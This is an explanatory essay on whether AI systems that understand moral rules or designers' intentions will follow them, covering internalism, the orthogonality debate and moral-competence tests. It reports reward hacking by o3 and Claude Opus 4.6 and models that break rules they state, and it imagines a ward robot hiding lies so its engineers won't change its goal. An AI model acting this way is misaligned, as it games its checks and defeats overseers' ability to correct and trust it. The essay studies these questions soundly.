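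When a robot's model of the world doesn't match the terms of its utility function, the robot needs either someone to ask or its own understanding of why those terms matter. Suppose the function refers to pain, but the model separates the nerve signal from the distress. The robot could ask a nurse and store her answer that only distress counts. Later its model might also separate distress from the memory of distress, which would matter for a sedative that leaves patients awake during a painful procedure but unable to remember it. The stored answer doesn't cover memory, so the robot has to ask again or trust whichever mapping fits best. A robot that understood why pain is bad could reason that the patient suffered during the procedure, whatever she says afterwards.

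## Knowing what a rule means without being moved by it

A robot could work out that the sedated patient suffered, agree that it is wrong to make patients suffer needlessly, and keep giving the drug. Philosophers disagree about whether such a robot understands the word "wrong". Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think that moral judgements usually motivate people, because most people want to behave well, but that someone could sincerely make such a judgement and not care.

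Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* illustrates the internalist view with a man who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. He replies that he is going home to bed, because he doesn't see why knowing this should motivate him to vote. The friend would probably be baffled, and might doubt that he had accepted the conclusion.

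Michael Smith argued for internalism in 1994 using cases where people change their moral views. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, and we expect her to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this by the nature of moral judgement. Externalists need a further desire to explain the change, and Smith thought it could only be a desire to do whatever is right. He objected that a good person cares directly about things like her friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice". Externalists reply that a good person can care about both. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir suggested that a wish to be moral may first lead someone to help a person in need, and that her concern for that person may then continue without that wish.

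### Inverted commas and colour words

The main evidence for externalism is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements as competently as anyone but is indifferent to them. R. M. Hare answered that such people use moral words in inverted commas. A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows he did "wrong", meaning only that he did what other people call wrong.

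Smith compared moral words with colour words. Suppose a woman blind from birth wears a device that lets her feel, through her skin, how surfaces reflect light. She calls things red when sighted people do, and the same property of the surfaces explains why she and they use the word. Some philosophers would still deny that she has fully mastered "red", because she can't have the visual experience. Her accuracy doesn't settle whether they are right. Smith argued that an amoralist's accuracy with "wrong" doesn't settle whether the amoralist has fully mastered that word either. He concluded that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail.

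David Brink argued in the 1980s that internalists don't take the amoralist seriously enough. We can imagine someone who recognises a demand as a real moral demand, not just a convention, yet asks why she should care. If internalists were right, her question would make no sense.

Bromwich replies that the two sides have different ideas of understanding. For externalists, being able to apply a word to the right things is enough, or nearly enough, for understanding it. Bromwich argues against this with an example from Tyler Burge. A man, whom she calls Albert, can reliably pick out sofas but believes that they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. Albert seems not to understand what a sofa is. Bromwich acknowledges that he says odd things about sofas, while an amoralist may say nothing odd about morality. Albert's case therefore shows that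 someone can apply a word correctly without understanding it, but gives little reason to think that the amoralist does this.

Svavarsdóttir's amoralist, Patrick, agrees that he has a duty to help a persecuted stranger and could do so with almost no trouble, but he can't be bothered. She thought internalists needed a good reason to rule out the plain description of him as someone who means what he says and doesn't care. Bromwich responds by giving Patrick a twin sister, Patricia, who accepts the same duty and helps. Externalists have to rule out that her judgement necessarily moved her, so neither example favours either side.

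### A machine that classifies wrong acts perfectly

Suppose the ward robot contains a detector that correctly labels each possible reply "wrong" or "not wrong". Nothing connects the detector to the program that chooses what to say, so the robot can label a lie "wrong" and still tell it.

Hare's diagnosis would fit a detector that had learned its labels from the staff, because its "wrong" would mean roughly "what the staff call wrong". But a perfect detector's labels would sometimes differ from the staff's. In 1961, for example, it would have labelled the Chicago doctors' silence about cancer as wrong, so it couldn't simply have been reporting what people called wrong. Smith's comparison still applies, since the blind woman's device might also be more accurate than sighted people's eyes.

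Smith held a weaker form of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement motivates anyone who is not practically irrational. On this view, a severely depressed person can know that she ought to feed her baby and feel no motivation to do it. A view like Smith's also suggests that a robot might still be making moral judgements if its detector normally controls what it says but a worn chip has cut the connection. On the same view, a robot whose detector was never connected to what it says has never made any moral judgements.

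On Ralph Wedgwood's account, a detector connected to nothing doesn't express the concept of wrongness. But the robot might use the detector to advise nurses, and might answer their objections well. Its verdicts would then guide the nurses' choices, though not its own. Such a robot would resemble Brink's amoralist, and it seems natural to say that it knows what "wrong" means. An internalist can reserve "moral judgement" for something more. Whichever term is used, the hospital would mainly care whether the detector controls what the robot says.

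### Understanding a goal and adopting it

The robot that maximises well-being can't be indifferent to its own utility function in this way, because it always takes the action with the largest v(a). It can, however, be indifferent to what its engineers meant by v. Suppose they filled in the numbers from patient satisfaction forms, and the robot later learns from conversations with them that they wanted patients to fare well and used the forms only as a measure. One might expect a sufficiently intelligent robot to correct itself:

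1. A machine intelligent enough to be a serious danger would understand people very well.
2. It would therefore know what its designers meant by its goal, including where their meaning differs from the literal goal.
3. A machine that knows this will pursue what they meant.
4. So a machine intelligent enough to be a serious danger would not pursue a harmful literal goal.

The argument appeals to a real oddity in some warnings about AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mention the "singularity paradox", Roman Yampolskiy's worry that people fear machines that are superintelligent yet too dumb to have common sense.

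The claims about what the machine would know are plausible, since language models can already explain what people probably meant by a badly worded request. The claim that it will pursue what they meant is much weaker. A con man may understand exactly what his victim wants and still cheat him. When the ward robot learns what the engineers meant, its model of the world improves, but v still gives the comforting lie the highest score. The new information affects the robot's choice only if it affects the expected score. For instance, the robot might realise that the engineers would change v if they noticed the lies, which would give it a reason to hide the lies.

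The claim holds for some designs. If the robot's goal were to do what the engineers meant, a better understanding of them would improve its behaviour. But someone would have to give it that goal, and its utility function would then have to refer to something in other people's minds. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might have practical reasons to treat people well, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. The paper argues that each is insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately provide for it.

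### Müller and Cannon's two notions of intelligence

Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Many people combine it with the prediction that machines will greatly surpass human intelligence and escape human control. They conclude that such machines could threaten humanity's existence, for example by turning everything into paperclips.

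Müller and Cannon are willing to accept both the thesis and the prediction, but argue that "intelligence" means different things in each. The prediction is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the word has the same meaning in both.

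Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that only searches for chess moves has no information about the world outside the board, so it is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise that it could win more often with a larger power supply or without human opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can step back that far couldn't also wonder whether winning is worth it. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never that some things matter more than winning.

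Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent Go player could consider any of these thoughts but need not accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. So if killing everyone makes no difference to the number of wins, the claim that it has negative utility is false in the machine's terms.

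This answer works better for "utility" than for "wrong". If each agent's moral words referred to its own goals, a nurse who told the machine that killing is wrong wouldn't be disagreeing with it. Horgan and Timmons used their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment to raise the same problem for the causal account.

Häggström's main argument is that even a machine that reflected on its goal would usually keep it. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and changing goals would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps the goal it has. It would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a more powerful machine could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain a heap of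 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

People sometimes revise their deepest aims, as Müller and Cannon emphasise. Häggström suspects this is because we don't clearly know what our final goals are. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise.

Both replies are reasonable if a machine has one fixed final goal, but they don't show that capable machines will have one. Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular for this reason. The language models whose rankings of moral violations changed when researchers swapped the options are poor examples of machines with a fixed final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to inferring that an intelligent machine with bad goals is likely merely because one is possible. Müller and Cannon's argument is more effective against that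 inference than against the possibility itself.

### Which steps need realism and internalism

Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine would abandon a bad goal if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Even if it did, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

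Dung reports that, of the metaethicists in a 2020 survey, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41 per cent internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the combination of realism and internalism that the argument requires may be fairly uncommon.

Dung's more important objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't make anyone behave well. It allows that a superintelligent machine could say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine was not sincerely judging that killing is wrong. For internalism to be reassuring, we would also have to show that a superintelligent machine must make real moral judgements, and intelligence can't guarantee this if the machine lacks the motivation.

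Häggström's third condition is also stronger than ordinary internalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary internalists allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation. A machine could satisfy this weaker internalism by having a faint reluctance to kill people and a much stronger desire for paperclips.

| Step | Does it need moral realism? | Does it need internalism? |
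|---|---|---|
| The machine learns what its designers meant | No | No |
| It therefore pursues what they meant | No | No, since "they meant this" is not a moral judgement |
| By reflecting, it discovers an objective moral truth that condemns its goal | Yes | No |
| It therefore gives up the goal | Only because the previous step does | Yes, in a form strong enough to outweigh its other aims |

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with moral realism. Dung points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning, so a superintelligent machine might write the best papers in ethics and not care about their conclusions. Müller and Cannon had already considered this possibility and argued that anyone who relies on it must explain how someone can have moral insight without moral motivation. Brink's example of the amoralist is one attempt at an explanation.

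Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to morally relevant features may be closely tied to other kinds of learning, so machines with high general intelligence would tend to learn this too. But "respond" could mean either noticing that a patient is frightened or caring that she is, and a clever manipulator also needs to notice her fear. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to solve a wide range of real problems using almost any reward. If they couldn't, intelligence would put some limits on a system's goals.

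### Models that can state a rule and break it

The behaviour of current models bears on the claim that a system will do what people want once it understands them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that several leading models had engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way nobody intended. For example, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but its code fetched the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked o3 whether its approach matched the user's intentions, o3 said no.

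An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 knew this while it was working, and the question may have suggested that something was wrong. Cases where the instructions forbid cheating are better evidence. The forum post *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes four test scenarios in which o3 gamed the task more than four other models did, often when told not to.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews more recent cases. In a report covering February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a programming test. Citing that report and another study, Rogero writes that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even as they mention them in their written reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo Research also trained o3 on information about what its users and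 developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 tended to favour the grading program, increasingly so as training went on.

These are counterexamples to the claim that a system will pursue what people meant once it knows what that is. They don't refute motivational internalism, because "this is not what the user wanted" is not a moral judgement. The evidence so far is mixed on whether greater intelligence will eventually lead systems to do what they know people meant. Rogero cites three comparisons. Two found that more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one developer's models. The third found that more capable models cheated less.

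What the models say about a rule and what they do may also come from separate capacities, so it may be a mistake to describe them as knowing the rule and not caring about it. When a person's words and actions conflict, we usually suspect insincerity or weakness of will, because we assume that both come from the same understanding. But a language model may have learned to answer questions about cheating by training on text and conversation, and to get high scores by training on scored tasks. Two results fit this explanation. The dispatcher models kept endorsing their charter after a few altered examples had changed their choices. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that a model became more deceptive after it had learned to reward hack, and that training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

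Lu distinguishes a machine's capacity to reason about morality from its capacity to intend what is right according to its own principles and to revise those principles. On Lu's account, a machine has an ethics of its own only if these capacities work together. A model that answers moral questions well but cheats anyway may therefore lack the connection between them.

The separation is probably incomplete, since some models mention the instruction while breaking it. Researchers have also had some success with "inoculation prompting", in which they tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still learn to hack, but the hacking is less likely to lead to deception and other misbehaviour. This would be hard to explain if a model's information about what is allowed had no influence on how it learned to act. According to Rogero, however, the method has gaps and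 researchers don't fully understand why it works.

Some models may not regard their reward hacking as cheating. In another 2026 study that Rogero cites, 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often presented the hack as a legitimate solution. These models resemble the one that called a shiv "just a small weapon" more than they resemble Brink's amoralist.

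A hospital would need to respond differently in each case. If the ward robot had learned to talk about deception separately from learning how to reply to patients, further lessons about the rule might improve only what it says about deception. If it had rationalized a misleading reply as not deceptive, the hospital would have to correct its interpretation of the rule. If it understood that the reply was deceptive but gave more weight to its satisfaction score, explaining the rule again would not help.

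## How to test whether a system understands a moral rule

If the ward robot misleads a patient, the obvious way to check whether it understood the rule is to ask it about right and wrong. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser described a Moral Turing Test, in which the judge asks only about morality. The machine passes if judges can't reliably identify it. But judges could identify a machine because it answered better than a person would. Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a comparative version, which the machine passes if judges consider its answers at least as moral as the person's.

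Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran simplified versions of both tests with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why some act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and an undergraduate had written the other. The researchers had picked the best of the students' answers. Before participants knew that a computer had written any of the passages, they preferred GPT-4's on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. It failed the other test because participants who were trying to identify the computer's passages did so more often than they would have by guessing. The researchers suggest that participants may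 have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality.

These ratings measure how the passages struck their readers. A student who had memorised a sample answer about armed robbery would also do well, and GPT-4 had presumably read many explanations of why robbery is wrong. The participants couldn't ask a follow-up question or change the case. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. Its passages were relevant to the acts, which is some evidence that GPT-4 had internal states about robbery and harm, but the test can't show whether it grasped the reasons it gave. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people this impressed by a model may accept harmful advice from it.

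### What someone who understands can do

Alison Hills's 2009 account of moral understanding suggests better questions. Suppose a trustworthy friend tells someone that an act is wrong and why. Hills argued that the listener can then know both things without understanding why the act is wrong, because she may be unable to use the reason herself.

It would be wrong to tell the patient her scan was clear, because she would then make decisions about her treatment based on a falsehood. On Hills's account, someone who understands why this is wrong has the following abilities, at least to some extent, and each suggests a test for the robot.

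| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation of the verdict | Give the robot an explanation with one faulty step and ask it to find the fault |
| Explain the verdict in her own words | Ask for an explanation that a child could follow, without the words "lie" or "deceive" |
| Reach the verdict from the reason | Describe a reply that would leave the patient choosing a treatment on a false belief, and see whether the robot rejects it |
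| Reach the right verdict in a similar case from a similar reason | Show it a consent form that leaves out a common side effect, and see whether it objects |
| Find the reason, given the verdict | Tell it that the reply is wrong, list five true facts about the reply, and ask which one makes it wrong |
| Find the reason, given the verdict in a similar case | Tell it that the consent form is wrong and ask why |

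The tests with the consent form matter most, because a robot could pass most of the others by repeating what a nurse had told it. None of the tests requires the robot to care about patients, so even a perfect score would show that it understands the reason for the rule without showing that the reason motivates it.

The list may be unfair to some people. A kind nurse may always notice when someone is misleading a patient but be very bad at explaining why it is wrong. Language models tend to be better at explaining than at noticing. Because they produce explanations so easily, a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a nurse.

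### Imitation, many considerations and many voices

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, quotes them as saying that proof of competence is likely the "best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes three difficulties that Haas and colleagues see in testing for moral competence.

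A model that seems to understand a moral rule may only be reproducing moral reasoning from its training data, which is known as the facsimile problem. Arno Libert, Derck Prinzhorn and Daan Henselmans encountered it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* when they reworded a published test that tempts an AI trading agent to use inside information. Three of the seven models they tried never made the illegal trade in 27,000 runs. The results couldn't show whether those models were firmly opposed to insider trading or whether their developers had trained them to recognise a well-known test. Another model, Llama 3.3, made the trade in 0 to 88.7 per cent of runs, depending on superficial details such as the company's name. Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new cases and keeping them unpublished.

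Testing is also difficult because many considerations bear on a moral verdict, and they interact. When the robot refuses to hand over a pill, it might be responding to the patient's consent, her age, the nurse's tone or the word "placebo". To find out which, testers have to change one of these and hold the rest fixed. Even ten considerations, each either present or absent, produce 1,024 versions of the case.

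Haas and colleagues also point out that a model can answer from many moral standpoints, some of which contradict each other. A nurse can explain what a strict utilitarian would say about her patient, but she also has her own view. It is less clear which of a model's answers, if any, represents its view, so a test may measure only the standpoint that one prompt brought out.

A model's usual answers may cover too few standpoints. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas. The models matched people's judgements well when most people agreed, but failed to capture the range of opinion when people were divided, and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values greatly reduced the gap, so they could apparently draw on the missing standpoints. Testers who use only uncontroversial cases would miss the gap.

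### Noticing what matters

Most tests don't cover Hills's questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that researchers have mainly checked whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared cases. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, add that a correct verdict may come from a sound inference or from an accidental pattern in the training data. They graded the written reasoning of openly available models and found it weakest in abduction, which means inferring an explanation from what it explains. Hills's test of finding the reason for a given verdict requires similar reasoning.

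A person has to notice that a fact matters before she can reason from it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave cases to six language models and to members of the public. They asked each respondent to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs.

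The 12 cases in the first experiment came from published work, so their authors had already picked out the features that matter. The assessors rated no model's answers below the human answers on any of the five tasks, and they rated four of the six models higher than the humans at listing those features.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models now did moderately worse than the public at listing the features, and none did better. The researchers estimated that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second.

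There are reasons to be cautious about both results. Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each case, which set a higher standard than an average person would meet. In the second experiment they also included answers from professional philosophers, and the assessors rated these no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better at such cases, or the assessors may not have recognised better answers. Developers have also replaced all six models since.

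Several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). Instead of using human assessors, they compared each model's answers with its own answers to a cleaner version of the same case. They generated 1,000 short cases and added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers then used another network to score how close in meaning each feature on one list was to its nearest match on the other, with a maximum score of 1.

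The average similarity between a model's lists for the same case ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with only 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. The researchers point out that a model could look perfectly stable by giving the same generic list every time. The comparison partly addresses this problem, because such a model's lists would be just as similar for unrelated cases as for the same case.

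The average can still be high when a list omits an important feature. Suppose five of the six features on a list have perfect matches and the nearest match for the sixth scores 0.5. The average is then about 0.92, even if the missing feature is that the patient agreed not to be told. The added material changed how many features most of the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided up the same points differently, but they can't rule out that some of the changes were morally important.

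The method of marking can also make a large difference. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar re-examined a test on which models had seemed weak. In that test, a model analyses a dilemma in writing and another model checks the analysis against criteria written by philosophers. Leading models had met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the criteria were too specific by the test's own standards, for example because they required a good point to appear in one particular form. After other models rewrote these criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The re-examination also produced marking schemes that captured most of the considerations in human ones.

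The rewriting may have made the criteria fairer, but it probably also made them easier to meet. The score of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose from 69.7 to 89.0, about the same as the leading models. Four other small models wrote marking schemes that captured 81 to 86 per cent of the philosophers' considerations, although their analyses scored only 53 to 58 under the original criteria. Small models probably did this well because listing relevant considerations requires much less understanding than using them, not because they understand morality nearly as well as large models.

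All these tests of noticing give evidence about whether a system has internal states about morally relevant facts. They are not enough to show that it grasps a reason, because a system could know which facts people usually mention without knowing how those facts support a verdict.

### One dilemma in five wordings

In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues looked at what models do. Nine models acted as agents in three simulated jobs, each of which ended in a choice between two defensible actions:

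- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It can enter a code to stop the leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for approval.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already said she can't afford it.
- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about her data directly, or follow its instructions and send her a link to the privacy policy.

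The researchers wrote each dilemma in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact. They also set the stakes at five levels. The upgrade, for instance, cost anything from a trivial amount to half the customer's monthly pension. Each model faced every combination of wording and stakes 100 times. Neither action counted as correct. The researchers looked instead for four conditions that they thought any coherent moral policy should meet:

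- Stability: rewording the dilemma doesn't change how often the model takes the action.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, that rate stays level or moves in one direction, without going back and forth.
- Decisiveness: at each level of stakes, the rate is close to 0 or 1, not close to a half.
- Pareto viability: if new information makes everyone involved favour one option, and the people in charge permit it, the model chooses it.

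To see how stability is calculated, suppose the patient asks for her result an hour before the doctor is due, and the robot can either tell her or wait. It tells her in 80 per cent of runs with three of the wordings and in 30 per cent with the other two.

1. The average rate is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.6.
2. The variance between the wordings is (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.3²) / 4 = 0.075.
3. Even if wording had no effect, the rates would differ slightly by chance. With 100 runs for each wording, chance accounts for a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024. Subtracting this leaves 0.0726.
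4. The variance would be largest, at 0.30, if the robot always told her with three wordings and never with the other two. Its stability is therefore S = 1 − √(0.0726 / 0.30), or about 0.51.

If the five rates had been 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65, the variance would be smaller than chance alone would produce, so the robot would score a perfect 1. With several levels of stakes, the researchers average the corrected variances before taking the square root.

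No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas. For eight of the nine models, changing the wording moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points at one or more levels of stakes. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at one level of stakes in one dilemma. Doing well in one dilemma didn't predict doing well in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the question about data.

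The models did better on monotonicity. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9. As the price of the upgrade rose, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96 per cent to 2 per cent. A model's recommendations can therefore respond sensibly to the stakes and still depend heavily on the wording.

Because the models had to act, this experiment also gives some evidence about whether moral considerations motivate them, in the weak sense of controlling what they do. Asking a model for its opinion can't show this, since some models stated a rule while breaking it. But the simulations were scripted, and a model might act differently in a real job.

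### Unstable verdicts and stable ones

People's moral verdicts also depend on how dilemmas are presented. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The philosophers still know what "wrong" means, so some sensitivity to presentation is compatible with understanding, but the degree matters. Libert and colleagues didn't run their dilemmas with people, so their results can't be compared directly with human ones. However, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites a 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in which models showed stronger versions of human biases. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could change when the researchers reversed the question.

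Unstable verdicts may also come from weak commitment. A nurse who understands honesty but thinks there is equally good reason to tell the patient now and to wait for the doctor might do either, depending on how a colleague describes the situation. Libert and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, where one would expect this kind of instability.

If weak commitment were the whole explanation, the models should have chosen correctly once new information settled the matter. GPT-5.4 fits this prediction, since it was unstable and indecisive about the customer's data but always chose correctly when everyone favoured the same option. Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 fit it less well, because they were indecisive about the dilemma and also did badly on the settled versions. Libert and colleagues leave open whether a model has an underlying policy that the wording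 obscures or has no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings. Looking inside the models for a moral representation that stays the same across all five wordings and controls the choice might help decide between these possibilities.

A system can also be stable without understanding anything. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak case. According to the researchers, several of the smaller models did well on this case by consistently deferring to the site's engineer, however high the stakes, unless new information settled the matter. A two-line program could follow the same rule. The researchers therefore call their conditions a floor, and they warn that training models to score well might encourage rigid rule-following.

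In principle, an enormous lookup table could pass any test of behaviour, including all of Hills's, though nobody could build one that covered every conversation on a ward. A system that handles many new cases correctly must be using some pattern, but that pattern could be what people tend to say about such cases rather than the reason the act is wrong.

Testers can distinguish a system that responds to the reason for a rule from one that only behaves consistently by combining rewording with changes to the reason. Results from Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why both are needed. In the dilemma about data, it told the customer the details at every level of stakes. It often still did so when the reason for answering directly had been removed, with the legal team warning that the internal documents contained errors and the customer saying she would rather read the policy online.

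On the ward, the test could pair the patient in the drug trial, who agreed that she might get a placebo, with a patient who is about to get one without having been asked. Researchers would describe each case in five ways and let the robot choose whether to give the pills. A robot that applies the rule against deception literally would withhold them from both patients, while one that has learned to cooperate with drug trials would give them to both. If the robot gave the pills only to the patient who had agreed, under all five wordings, this would be good evidence that it understood why consent matters, especially if it did the same with cases unlike any in its training. The result would also show that consent controlled what the robot did, though not that the robot cared about either patient.
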